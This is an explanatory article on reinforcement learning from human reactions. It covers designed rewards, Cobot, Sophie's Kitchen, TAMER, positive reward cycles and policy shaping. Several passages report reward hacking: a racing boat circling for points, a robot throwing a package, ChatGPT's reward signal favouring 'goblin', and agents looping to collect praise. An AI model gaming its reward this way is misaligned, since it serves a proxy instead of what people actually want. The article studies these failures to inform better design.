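# Learning rewards from interaction with people instead of designing them

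## Rewards, designed rewards and learning from people's reactions

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring a high total reward over time. The reward is a number the agent receives at each step. Usually an engineer writes the rule that computes it before training starts, such as one point for winning the game and minus one for hitting a wall. A smaller line of research, which goes back to chat-room agents of 2000, takes the reward from people's reactions to the agent while it acts, such as praise, frowns, clicks or follow-up messages. These reactions have to be converted into numbers by some rule. The methods differ mainly in who or what supplies that rule, and in what must be true of people for the rule to work.

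### The loop

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) illustrates the basic quantities with a corridor of five cells. The agent stands in one of the three middle cells and can step up or down. The game ends when it reaches either end cell. Entering the bottom cell gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0.

The cell that the agent occupies is the state, and the step it takes is the action. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly with some randomness. On every turn the agent observes the state and picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward. The usual formal model is the Markov decision process, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) sets out in full. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action,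 a reward function $R(s,a)$, a distribution over starting states and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

The discount factor sets how much later rewards count. What the agent tries to maximise is the expected value of the discounted return,

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

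With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent has a slight incentive to reach it sooner. In the middle cell of the corridor, neither $\gamma = 0$ nor $\gamma = 1$ gives the agent a reason to prefer the shortest path. At $\gamma = 0$ only the next step matters, and neither stepping up nor stepping down gives an immediate reward. At $\gamma = 1$ a detour doesn't reduce the reward's value, so stepping up first is as good as stepping down. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the shortest path has the highest value.

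The value of a state, $V_\pi(s)$, is the return to expect from that state if the agent follows its policy $\pi$. The related quantity $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the return to expect if it first takes action $a$ and follows the policy afterwards. Subtracting the first from the second gives the advantage:

$$A_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$$

The advantage of an action measures how much better it is than what the current policy would do on average. Suppose that $\gamma = 0.9$ and the agent still flips a coin at every step. The middle cell is then worth about 0.38. Stepping down first raises the expected return to 0.60 and stepping up lowers it to 0.15, so the two actions have advantages of roughly +0.22 and −0.22. Many learning algorithms estimate advantages from experience and make actions with positive advantages more likely. Once the agent has learned always to step down, though, the middle cell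 is worth 0.9 and stepping down has an advantage of zero, because the agent does it anyway. The reward for each move is the same as before; only the policy has changed. This matters mainly when a person rather than a program gives the rewards, since people may praise an improvement and then stop once it has become routine.

### One decision at a time

Many practical problems, unlike the corridor, have no long chain of moves among which to divide the credit. In a contextual bandit (named after slot machines, the "one-armed bandits" of casinos), the agent sees a situation, makes one decision and collects one reward, and its choice doesn't affect which situation comes next. Murphy gives web advertising as the standard example, where the context is the page a reader is looking at, the action is the advertisement to show, and the reward is a click. A clinical trial has the same form, with the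 patient's characteristics as the context and the treatment as the action. The difficulty is that the agent learns only about the action it chose, so it must sometimes choose one that looks worse to find out whether it is.

Regret is the total expected reward, over all rounds, that the agent gives up while learning, compared with a reference policy, usually the best one. If one advertisement draws a click from 5% of a page's readers and another from 3%, each showing of the weaker one loses 0.02 expected clicks, and an agent that needs 1,000 such showings to learn which is better has a regret of 20 clicks. Theorems about bandits typically bound how fast regret grows. If it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

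The advertising example already uses a person's reaction. An engineer has decided that a reader's click counts as a reward of 1, so the system maximises clicks, whether or not readers are later glad they clicked.

### Designed rewards and how they fail

Taylor (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, points out that a human currently has to define the reward function, along with the states and actions. Defining a good reward function is hard. The most faithful reward is often 1 for success and 0 for everything else, but an agent that starts out moving at random may never succeed and so never learn anything. Designers therefore use reward shaping, which adds smaller rewards along the way for things that usually accompany success but are not success itself. In Murphy's example, a football-playing agent rewarded for touching the ball may learn to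 touch it, step back and touch it again.

Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that one kind of bonus is safe. Let $\Phi$ be any function that scores states, and give a bonus of $F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for moving from $s$ to $s'$. The intermediate terms cancel along any path, so with $\gamma = 1$ a loop earns a total bonus of zero. An arbitrary bonus doesn't have this guarantee. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gives a well-known example, in which an agent in a boat-racing game got points for hitting targets along the course. The boat circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets as they reappeared, and scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

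The same problem recently appeared in OpenAI's widely used chatbot, ChatGPT. After the company launched its model GPT-5.1 in late 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the cause was a reward signal meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this signal gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to answers to the same problem without those words. The Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin".

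Training applied the signal only under the Nerdy setting, yet mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without that setting. OpenAI attributes this partly to the use of answers from reinforcement learning as examples in later training. The company retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the signal, but its next model, GPT-5.5, had started training before anyone found the cause, and in the coding tool Codex it needed an explicit instruction not to mention the creatures. Nobody had intended to reward mentions of goblins, and the first clue came from users, who complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. Their complaints pointed to a problem that the reward had missed and prompted the check of the model's verbal habits.

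### Language models as reward designers

Much reward design is still manual. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, call it slow, brittle and dominated by trial and error. Since about 2023, however, researchers have increasingly used language models to write the reward function as code. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) gives a short history. Text2Reward generated such code from a description of the environment and refined it with human feedback. In Eureka, which followed, the language model proposes several reward programs, the system trains an agent on each, and the model revises its code using statistics from the training runs.

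Every candidate reward function requires a training run, so later work has tried to improve the search. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranges the attempts in a tree, so the language model can go back to an earlier reward function or borrow parts from another branch. This method beat earlier ones across 17 simulated control tasks. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Mo, 2026) reduces the evaluation needed by finding and reusing relevant components of reward functions.

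The results are good, and on the benchmarks in question usually better than what people had written. Lee and colleagues report that on 12 tabletop tasks for a robot arm, agents trained on detailed human-written rewards succeeded 74% of the time, against 87% with Eureka and 90% with their own system, which uses OpenAI's GPT-5. The difference between the two automatic methods shows up on harder tasks. Asked to have a humanoid robot push a package to a target, Eureka produced a reward that led the robot to throw it. The newer system first got a robot that leaned on the box with its torso. But here the language model watches video of the trained robot, and it could spot the problem and rewrite the code so that forward movement paid only while both hands were on the box. Over the successive revisions the score for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68. (Another language model, GPT-4.1,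 gave those scores from videos, so they measure agreement with the instruction as a model reads it.)

All of this still requires a designer. Gao and colleagues define the reward design problem as finding a reward $R$ such that the policy trained on $R$ scores as high as possible on an evaluation measure $F$. The language model writes $R$, but it has to be given $F$ or an instruction that serves the same purpose. That is reasonable to ask for when the task involves a package and a target. It is much less reasonable for a robot that tidies a house the way its owners like it, or for an assistant meant to be pleasant to talk to, because the people concerned may be unable to write down the standard they have in mind.

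### Reward from interaction

There are two established ways to learn such a standard without asking anyone to write it down. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations of good behaviour. The other method trains a network, called a reward model, to predict a reward using human judgements, usually comparisons between two pieces of behaviour. Both require people to do extra work for training, either demonstrating the task or judging behaviour.

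Reward from interaction comes from how people naturally react when an agent acts in front of them, though it also includes deliberate praise. The process repeats four steps. First, the agent acts; for example, a household robot puts a mug on the top shelf. Second, a person reacts; here, the owner sighs and moves the mug down. Third, a rule turns the reaction into a learning signal, such as −1 for the last placement. Fourth, a learning algorithm updates the policy so the robot is less likely to choose the top shelf next time.

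The methods differ in the third step. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) treats feedback as a measurement, taken by a button, slider or sensor, that the system must translate before it can learn from it. In this account, the measurement also depends on the state of the person, the interface and the agent at that moment. For example, an exhausted owner may sigh even when the mug is well placed.

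Evaluative feedback is a reaction intended as praise or criticism, such as a button press or a thumbs-up. Implicit feedback is a reaction that nobody intended as an evaluation but that is informative about one, such as a frown or a rephrased question. The two differ in the person's intention, which is hard to tell from the type of reaction alone. Someone may smile at a robot to encourage it or because they found its fall funny. Evaluative feedback is easier to interpret in one respect, because it is clear whether the person approves. But it also needs a rule for interpreting it, since a thumbs-up doesn't show whether it applies to the last action or the last minute, or whether it means "good" or only "better than before".

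Suppose a user asks an assistant for a recipe, reads the answer and writes back, "I said no dairy." The quantity of interest is the user's real satisfaction, called the latent reward because the assistant never observes it directly.

The designer can decide what reward each reaction gets. For example, any follow-up message within a minute could count as −1, just as a click counts as 1 in advertising. This approach takes little work and is easy to inspect, and it works to the extent that people behave as the designer imagined. But the rule in this example would also give −1 when a user writes back at once to say thank you.

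The second source is labelled examples. If some users also rate the answers they got, a network can learn from those cases to estimate satisfaction from the message alone. This learned function is called a reward decoder. Nobody has to guess in advance what a quick reply means, but the decoder works only if later users react much like those who gave ratings.

One can also learn rewards without labels by relying on statistical assumptions. For example, one might assume that the answer affects the user's message only through the user's satisfaction, and then look for a hidden quantity that would explain the observed pattern of answers and messages. This method depends entirely on the assumption. A user delighted with a dairy-free soup recipe would have to react the same way as one delighted with a dairy-free cake recipe, but in practice the second user may ask about oven temperatures.

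The last source is a pretrained language model's understanding of what people write. The model can recognise "I said no dairy" as a complaint without examples from this particular assistant, and it can identify what the complaint is about, which a bare −1 cannot convey. This approach assumes that users mean roughly what people in the model's training text meant by the same words. That assumption is reasonable for a remark about dairy, but less reliable for a polite "thanks, I'll try that" from somebody who has already decided to look elsewhere.

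## Praise and punishment treated as the reward (2000–2008)

In the first systems that learned from people's reactions, the designer assigned a fixed number to each kind of praise or criticism. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then treated that number as a reward from the environment. This works if people praise the agent for what it has just done, and praise the same behaviour at the same rate however long training lasts. Two projects, one in a chat world and one in a simulated kitchen, produced the early evidence on whether people do this.

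### Cobot

LambdaMOO is a text-only virtual world that Pavel Curtis founded in 1990 at the research centre Xerox PARC. It is laid out as a mansion, and each room is also a chat channel. Besides talking, users can type verbs such as "comfort" or "hug", which everyone in the room sees as actions. In September 1999, researchers, several of them at AT&T Labs, connected a program called Cobot to LambdaMOO, where it spent most of its time in the mansion's busy Living Room. At first Cobot spoke only when somebody addressed it. It chatted a little and answered questions about who interacted with whom, and it became very popular.

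In May 2000 the team let Cobot speak on its own initiative, once every few minutes. They could have written rules for when to say what. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2000), in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*, expected such rules to be inaccurate and to go stale as users' tastes shifted, so they had Cobot learn from the users instead. It chose among nine actions:

- staying silent;
- starting a topic, in four ways: Cobot could announce that it wanted to discuss sports, announce the same about politics, or quote a sentence from the sports or the political pages of the *Boston Globe*;
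- starting a "roll call", in two ways. This is a local word game in which someone announces, for example, "TIRED OF LEWINSKY ROLL CALL" and everyone who feels the same joins in. Cobot made its own from a noun or a verb phrase in the recent conversation;
- commenting on the state of the room ("It sure is quiet");
- introducing two users whom it had never seen interact.

Any user could type the verb "reward" or "punish" at Cobot, which gave it a positive or a negative number. The team also counted some verbs that users already directed at one another, often playfully, such as "hug" as a weak reward and "spank" as a weak punishment. Feedback counted towards Cobot's most recent unprompted action. Cobot also answered users' questions, so a reward meant for a good answer went to its last unprompted action instead. Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006), in *Cobot in LambdaMOO*, treat such mistakes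 as noise in the training.

Learning from a room full of people is harder because they want different things. Cobot learned a separate value function, an estimate of how much reward each action would bring, for each user and mixed the resulting policies according to who was in the room. Isbell and colleagues had three reasons for this. First, users plainly differed, and a single learner would have had to discover from scratch how much it mattered who was present. Second, data were scarce, at fewer than 700 training examples a month, and users would lose interest unless their training had a quick effect. Third, the team expected, correctly, that a few people would do a great deal of training, and with a single learner those people would have determined how Cobot treated everybody.

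For the method of mixing, the Cobot papers refer to Shelton, in *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning*. Its starting point is that rewards from different people aren't comparable. Someone who habitually gives twos where others give ones shouldn't get twice the control. Each person present therefore has a limited stock of votes, and the probability of action $a$ in situation $x$ is

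$$\pi(x,a) = \frac{\sum_s \alpha_s(x)\, v_s(x,a)}{\sum_s \alpha_s(x)}$$

The sums run over the people present. The term $v_s(x,a)$ is the share of person $s$'s vote that goes to action $a$, and $\alpha_s(x)$ is the share of that person's total influence that goes to situation $x$. Each person's $\alpha_s$ values add up to 1 across all situations, so giving one situation more influence leaves less for the others. The method stores an estimate of each person's preferences and recalculates the votes whenever someone arrives or leaves. It looks for a set of votes at which nobody could do better by voting differently.

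Shelton also uses a small simulation to show why one can't simply add the rewards up. Two sources each reward the agent for going round a different loop. An agent that maximises the total can earn as much from either loop, so it picks one and never visits the other. With votes, the agent chooses a direction at random each time it reaches the fork, so it goes round each source's loop some of the time.

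### Why Cobot's average reward fell

Between 10 May and 10 October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 actions of its own choosing, and at least one user rewarded or punished 3,171 of them, about 5%. Most of the 254 users who took part soon lost interest, with 218 reacting to 20 actions or fewer and only 15 reacting to 50 or more. One person, whom the papers call User M, reacted to 594.

Cobot's average reward fell, although a rising average is the normal sign that reinforcement learning is working. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues give two explanations in *Cobot*. The first is that users' tastes changed. LambdaMOO's users valued novelty, and a feature that delighted them when it was new could later irritate them. The second is that people stop giving feedback once the agent does what they want, because they see no need to keep rewarding correct behaviour or to punish an occasional mistake. Most reinforcement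 learning instead has what the paper calls an "automated and indefatigable reward source".

The evidence for the second explanation comes mainly from User M and another keen trainer, User S. Both had clear preferences, and both gave less feedback as Cobot learned them. Their feedback fell even when praise and punishment were counted together, so the decline wasn't just a shift from one to the other. But these are only two users, and they may have given less feedback because they were content with Cobot or because they were bored with training it.

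Since average reward was no use, the team looked at the entropy of the learned policies, which is 0 for a policy that always does the same thing and about 2.2 for one that picks evenly among nine actions. The policy for User M had an entropy of 0.03 and chose roll calls 99% of the time, compared with 22% for an even choice. The policy for User S had an entropy of 1.93 and chose comments on the state of the room 38% of the time, compared with 11% for an even choice. The policy's ranking of the nine actions matched their ranking by the user's average reward almost perfectly for User M and very closely for User S. Cobot's actual behaviour also shifted towards these users' preferences when they were in the room, and it chose more evenly among actions again when they left.

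A few users' preferences depended on the situation. User O seems to have disliked roll calls especially when there had already been several. User P followed Cobot to its home room, where it was usually alone, and apparently wanted different things from it there.

For the great majority of users, though, the learned policy stayed close to an even choice, because they had given too little feedback to learn from. The measures that replaced average reward compare Cobot's behaviour with the rewards it had received, so they show that Cobot learned what User M had rewarded. Neither these measures nor the falling feedback shows whether User M still enjoyed the roll calls after several months.

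### Sophie's Kitchen

Cobot's users came and went as they pleased, which made it hard to tell what they meant by a reward. Andrea Thomaz, Guy Hoffman and Cynthia Breazeal at the MIT Media Lab studied this in a more controlled setting, a computer game called Sophie's Kitchen. The player has to teach Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake. Sophie can turn left or right, pick things up, put them down and use one thing on another. It has to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. The game has about 10,000 states. Disasters, such as eggs in the oven, end the attempt with a reward of −1.

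Sophie learns by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each action it corrects the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big)$$

The part in brackets is the difference between the agent's new estimate, based on the reward $r$ and the best estimate for the new state $s'$, and its old one. The learning rate $\alpha$, which sets how far the estimate moves, was 0.3, and the discount factor $\gamma$ was 0.75. The player supplied $r$ by dragging the mouse up for a positive message or down for a negative one, anywhere from −1 to 1. Players could also click on an object to show that the message was about it. The algorithm did not use these clicks, but the researchers recorded them to find out what people were trying to say.

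In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal report on 18 players, who earned between $5 and $10 depending on how well Sophie baked at the end. All but one taught the task successfully, so rewards from untrained people did work. But the players didn't use the rewards in the way the algorithm was designed for.

Although the instructions described the messages as feedback, many players used them to tell Sophie what to do next. In the clearest case, 15 of the 18 players rewarded the empty bowl or the empty tray at least once while it was on the shelf. Sophie had done nothing with it yet, so the player can only have meant "pick this up". For eight players, fewer than half of the messages about an object concerned the one Sophie had just used. Q-learning treats every such message as feedback on the last action. If Sophie has just put down the spoon and the player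 rewards the bowl, the algorithm raises the value of putting down the spoon.

On average, 69.8% of players' rewards were positive, and most players gave more praise than punishment even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still mostly making mistakes. Some said in interviews that they thought Sophie would learn better from encouragement. Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that players may have felt ignored and stopped sending negative messages because Sophie didn't visibly react to them.

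Players gave 0.77 rewards per action on average, and the rate rose over the first three quarters of training. The researchers, with Cobot in mind, had expected it to decline over a session. Many players said they sent more messages once they realised these were helping. Over the same period, many stopped sending messages about objects, having correctly noticed that these had no special effect.

The opposite trends in the two projects needn't conflict. Sophie's players had a single session, a definite goal and a payment that depended on reaching it, whereas Cobot's users were passing time in a chat room over several months. In both projects, how much feedback people gave depended on what they thought it would achieve, and their expectations changed as the agent learned.

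### Changing the algorithm to suit the teacher

The group then changed Sophie to fit what players had been trying to do. Thomaz (2006), in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, describes a version with a separate channel for guidance. Before Sophie acts, the player can right-click an object to mean "use this next", and the algorithm then tries to choose an action that involves it. Players with this channel taught the task in fewer attempts and with fewer failures than players without it. In another version, Sophie looked at the objects it might use before choosing one, and looked around for longer when several actions seemed equally good. Players who saw this gave more guidance when Sophie was uncertain and less when it wasn't.

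A third change gave players a separate way to reward Sophie itself. MacQuarrie (2012), summarizing Thomaz and Breazeal's 2008 article on the whole series of experiments, reports that this evened out the numbers of positive and negative messages. That fits the idea that players had meant some of the earlier praise as encouragement.

The last change dealt with criticism. Thomaz argues that praise means only that the action was good, while criticism can mean that the action was bad but also that the current state is bad and Sophie should get out of it. So after any message below −0.25, Sophie reversed its last action if it could, for instance by putting down what it had just picked up. The negative number still went into the Q-learning update.

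Ninety-seven people played over the web, some with the old version and some with the new one:

| Average per player | Standard version | With undo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 6.94 | 4.37 | −37% |
| Failed attempts before the first success | 6.4 | 3.87 | −40% |
| Actions before the first success | 208.86 | 164.93 | −21% |
| Different states visited | 48.3 | 42 | −13% |
| Actions in total | 255.68 | 224.2 | −12% |

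All of these differences except the last are statistically significant. The gain is largest for failures, which matter most for a physical robot that can break things. It came entirely from interpreting the same mouse movements better. But a designer again supplied the interpretation, this time after watching people teach, and it is specific to a world where most actions have an obvious opposite.

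### A reward that changes with the learner

These repairs did not change the core of the algorithm. It still used the person's number as the reward $r$, and the agent still tried to collect as much reward as possible over time.

Treating praise as the reward can go wrong when the person stops giving it. Suppose a person has praised an action until its estimated value is 1, is now satisfied and says nothing more. If silence counts as a reward of 0 and no later rewards are in prospect, Sophie's update rule cuts the estimate to 0.7 after one unpraised repetition and to 0.49 after two. The agent unlearns the action because doing it correctly led the person to stop praising it. Cobot used a different algorithm, and User M's feedback dwindled without stopping, so the preference for roll calls survived. Cobot's falling average reward was still the same effect on a larger scale, since by that measure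 it appeared to be failing as it learned to please people.

Generous encouragement causes the opposite problem. An agent praised for trying may go in circles to collect more praise, as the racing boat did to collect points. Later work on feedback studied this problem directly.

Thomaz and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning ordinarily assumes that the reward is stationary, meaning a fixed function of what happens in the environment. But a person's reaction also depends on what the agent did in the past, what the person expects it to do next and whether they think another message will help. Isbell and colleagues likewise list stationary rewards among the standard assumptions that LambdaMOO "clearly violated". If a person can be equally pleased with the same action on two occasions but praise it only once, the sum of their signals doesn't measure how well the agent is doing, and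 an agent built to maximise that sum has the wrong objective.

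## Feedback treated as a judgement of the action (2009–2019)

From 2009 on, several groups built agents that treat a trainer's reaction as a judgement of a recent action and aim to do what the trainer would approve of. A designer still writes the rule that converts reactions into a learning signal. But because the agent no longer adds up rewards over time, trainers have to consider each action's later consequences when they judge it.

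### TAMER

The best-known system of this kind is TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), which Knox and Stone (2009) introduced in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent that loses a game has to work out which of its many moves caused the loss. A person watching can often tell when the move is made. In Tetris, for example, someone who sees a piece leave a hole in the stack knows at once that the move was bad, although the harm comes many pieces later. If that person presses a key to show disapproval, the key press labels the move, and predicting such labels is an ordinary supervised learning problem.

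Let $H(s,a)$ be the feedback that the trainer would give for action $a$ in state $s$. TAMER learns an estimate of it, $\hat H(s,a)$, by repeating three steps:

1. Add up the feedback $h$ that has arrived since the last time step.
2. If $h$ is not zero, move the estimate for the last action towards $h$. If it is zero, change nothing.
3. Predict the feedback for every action now available, and take the one with the highest prediction.

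In the versions that Knox and Stone tested, the estimate is a weighted sum of features of the state and action, $\hat H(s,a) = w \cdot f(s,a)$. With a learning rate $\alpha$, the second step is

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\big(h - w\cdot f(s,a)\big)\,f(s,a)$$

This resembles the Q-learning rule in Sophie's Kitchen, with two changes. The discount factor is 0, so the update ignores the estimated value of the next state. Silence has no effect, since a silent trainer may be distracted or have left satisfied. A trainer who stops praising therefore no longer erases what the agent has learned.

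The agent doesn't need to experiment at random. When it does something unwanted, the trainer punishes it until the predicted feedback for that action falls below the prediction for some other action, which the agent then tries. This only works if the trainer knows which actions are good.

In a fast task, the key press comes several actions late. Knox and Stone deal with this by assuming a probability density $p(x)$ for the trainer's reaction time. An action that began $t_i$ seconds before the key press and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it gets the credit

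$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} p(x)\,dx,$$

which is the probability that the trainer was reacting to it. Suppose that each action lasts 0.15 seconds, that reaction times are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, and that the key press comes just as an action ends. That action gets no credit, because nobody reacts so fast. The one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each. The update then uses the features of all these actions, weighted by their credit.

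Nine people trained agents to play Tetris. After two practice runs, their agents cleared an average of 66 lines a game by the third game. An earlier learning algorithm cleared 5 lines at that stage and needed about 120 games to reach 50. Methods that search over whole policies eventually did far better. A genetic algorithm reached more than 580,000 lines a game, but it needed 3,000 games and had learned nothing in the first 500. Most of the human trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent.

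Nineteen people also trained agents on Mountain Car, a standard test in which a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley until it is fast enough to climb out. The agent acts about every 0.15 seconds, so trainers couldn't react to individual actions. On average, TAMER consistently beat a conventional algorithm tuned to learn quickly. It also beat one tuned for twenty attempts, but only in the first five attempts, and the two were about level after that. The four trainers without a background in computer science did at least as well as the other fifteen.

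So untrained people can bring an agent to a decent standard in a few attempts. However, the agent learns the trainer's opinion of individual moves, and the final Tetris scores suggest that this leaves out much of what it needs to play well.

### Positive cycles

Knox and Stone originally ignored future feedback because adding it up seemed unnecessary. In 2012, they found in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* that adding it up can be harmful. They first compared how much people praise and punish. Of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents, 45 gave more praise than punishment in total, and the other gave equal amounts. The 46 included eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines a game.

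Generous praise becomes a problem when an agent looks ahead and can return to where it started. A positive cycle is a loop of actions that earns more praise than punishment. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues built one into an experiment on training a virtual dog. The dog starts at the bottom left of a three-by-three grid of tiles and should walk up the left side and along the top to a house at the top right. The other four tiles are a garden it must avoid.

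Suppose the owner gives +0.5 for each correct step, including a step out of the garden back onto the path, and −0.5 for each step into the garden or further through it. The dog goes up, up and right, which brings it next to the house. Then it turns down, down and left through the garden and is back at the start. The reactions add up to

$$0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 - 0.5 - 0.5 + 0.5 = +1$$

Each reaction was reasonable on its own, but the dog has gained a point without entering the house. It can repeat this to gain more points, whereas entering the house ends both the session and the praise.

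Whether an agent walks this loop depends on its discount factor $\gamma$. Suppose the agent is standing next to the house and no single reaction can exceed 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, walking the loop forever is worth about 16 and entering the house at most 1, so the agent keeps walking the loop. (Some shorter loops are worth even more.) With $\gamma = 0$, it compares only the −0.5 for stepping into the garden with the praise for entering the house, so it goes in. Ng's bonuses avoid the problem because a loop earns nothing in total, but people don't follow such a formula when they praise a dog.

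To see how common such loops are, Knox and Stone took the feedback models that TAMER had learned from the 19 Mountain Car trainers and used each as the reward function for an agent that looked ahead. All 19 models led to the worst possible score with $\gamma = 1$, and 18 did with $\gamma = 0.99$. For every model, the agent with $\gamma = 1$ collected more predicted praise per attempt than the agent with $\gamma = 0$, which did get out of the valley. The far-sighted agents therefore scored badly because they had the wrong objective, not because they failed to optimize it.

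These trainers had taught a short-sighted agent, and might have reacted differently to a far-sighted one. In a second experiment, 42 people taught a simulated robot to navigate a grid of 30 cells with walls. Each person's robot had a fixed discount factor between 0 and 1 from the start, and fewer people succeeded when it was higher. Some people adapted, and those with far-sighted robots gave less praise in proportion to punishment. One reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. But the feedback of 35 of the 42 still contained at least one positive cycle.

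Lower discount factors limit the damage, and earlier projects had used lower ones than is usual with programmed rewards, such as 0.7 for Cobot. Nobody had pointed out this pattern until then.

Short-sightedness also has drawbacks, because the trainer has to approve the route step by step, and if something later blocks it, the agent has learned nothing about where the route was supposed to lead. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) offers a partial solution. When the agent reaches the goal, it returns to the start and treats this as one more step in a session that never ends. In the dog example, the four steps to the house now earn +2 and lead back to the beginning. No other loop earns more per step, so the dog collects praise at least as fast by going home as it would any other way.

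With this change, people successfully taught agents with a discount factor of 0.99. Further tests suggested that these agents had learned where the goal was as well as how to get there. But the grid was small enough for the agent to recalculate the value of every cell about 40 times per step. When it updated mostly the cells near its current position, as algorithms for larger problems tend to do, the surplus of praise caused problems again.

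### What people mean by praise

The frequency of positive cycles doesn't show what the trainers intended. They may have meant their praise as an incentive and been careless about loops. Or they may have meant it as a comment, roughly "that was the right thing to do", in which case they had no reason to avoid loops. In a task with only one decision, such as whether to press a lever, both intentions lead to the same feedback. On the dog's path they should lead to different feedback, because somebody designing incentives should make sure that the loop doesn't give a net positive reward.

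In the first experiment by Ho and colleagues, 39 people recruited online watched 24 dogs make one move each. After every move they set a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1). For 36 of the 39, the reactions to the six steps of the loop added up to a positive number, so completing the loop would reward a dog overall. The average total was +1.20. About nine in ten also said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all.

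Seventeen of the 39 participants rewarded the dog's correct steps and punished its incorrect ones. Another seventeen rewarded the dog for being in a permissible place, so a dog that stayed on the path got praise even when it was walking away from the house. Only one participant gave feedback that would have suited a reward-maximising dog.

Rewarding places produces the worst cycles, since a dog can collect praise by pacing up and down the path. It also doesn't fit well with the idea of praise as a comment on the action, because a dog that took it that way would conclude that walking backwards was correct. Misunderstanding the task explains little of this behaviour, since twelve of these seventeen people had mentioned getting to the house when they described the task in their own words. They may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path first and to go home later.

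Judging single moves by unfamiliar dogs is an artificial task, so in the second experiment 37 people trained one dog over eight "days". They believed it was learning from them, but its improvement was programmed in advance. On the last day it walked the loop, and this time 24 of the 37 gave positive feedback overall, with an average of +0.67. Praise for correct steps shrank as the dog improved but didn't disappear.

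People might have removed the cycle if the training had gone on longer. Ho, Cushman and colleagues repeated the experiment in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), using a dog that performed perfectly for seven days before it walked the loop. The average fell to +0.19, statistically indistinguishable from zero. So people do gradually withdraw praise, and with enough practice the loop may stop giving a net reward. Correct steps on the way to the house still earned about +0.43 each.

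The 2019 paper also replaced the programmed dog with dogs that learned. Each of three experiments had 180 participants and six kinds of learner. Four kinds tried to maximise the feedback they received, and the other two treated it as evidence about which behaviour the teacher wanted. A simulated teacher that gave incentives could train all six, so the task was possible. The human teachers got every kind of learner to stay on the path, but the feedback-maximising ones often didn't finish because they walked about collecting praise instead of entering the house.

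Participants could see this happening, but they didn't cut the praise for the steps before the house any more for these learners than for the others. In the first of the three experiments, they even gave slightly more of it to the reward-maximising learners that could plan ahead, which were the best at exploiting it. People tended to be worse at teaching algorithms that were better at maximising reward. The overall result was the same when the learner was a four-year-old boy called Alex and the rewards were only words.

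This is difficult to explain if people think of praise as an incentive, because they could easily withdraw an incentive that was visibly backfiring. The evidence is limited, since the pupils were figures on a screen and the training lasted ten short sessions. The owner of a real dog that circled for treats might realize what was happening. This limitation matters less for the design of agents, because most people who give an agent feedback won't spend months learning how.

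Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, argue that treating feedback as information is also the better way to learn from it. In one example, a mentor praises Allen for writing in short, clear sentences, but stops reading his work after he graduates. If the praise were only a reward, Allen should return to his old habits once it stopped, but if he learned something about good writing from it, he has a reason to continue. People also seem to expect punishment to convey information. Later experiments by Sarin, Ho and colleagues, reported in *Punishment*, found that people expect a punishment that sends a message without imposing a loss on the offender to work as well as one that imposes a loss.

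### Policy shaping

If a reaction is information, the agent can treat it as evidence and apply probability theory. Shane Griffith and colleagues proposed this in 2013 under the name policy shaping. (Two of the colleagues were Charles Isbell, who had worked on Cobot, and Andrea Thomaz.) In their method, each reaction is a label, "right" or "wrong", and the trainer gives the correct label with probability $C$. Let $\Delta$ be the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones that an action has received in a given state. If the action was as likely to be right as wrong to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

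$$P(a \text{ is right in } s) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

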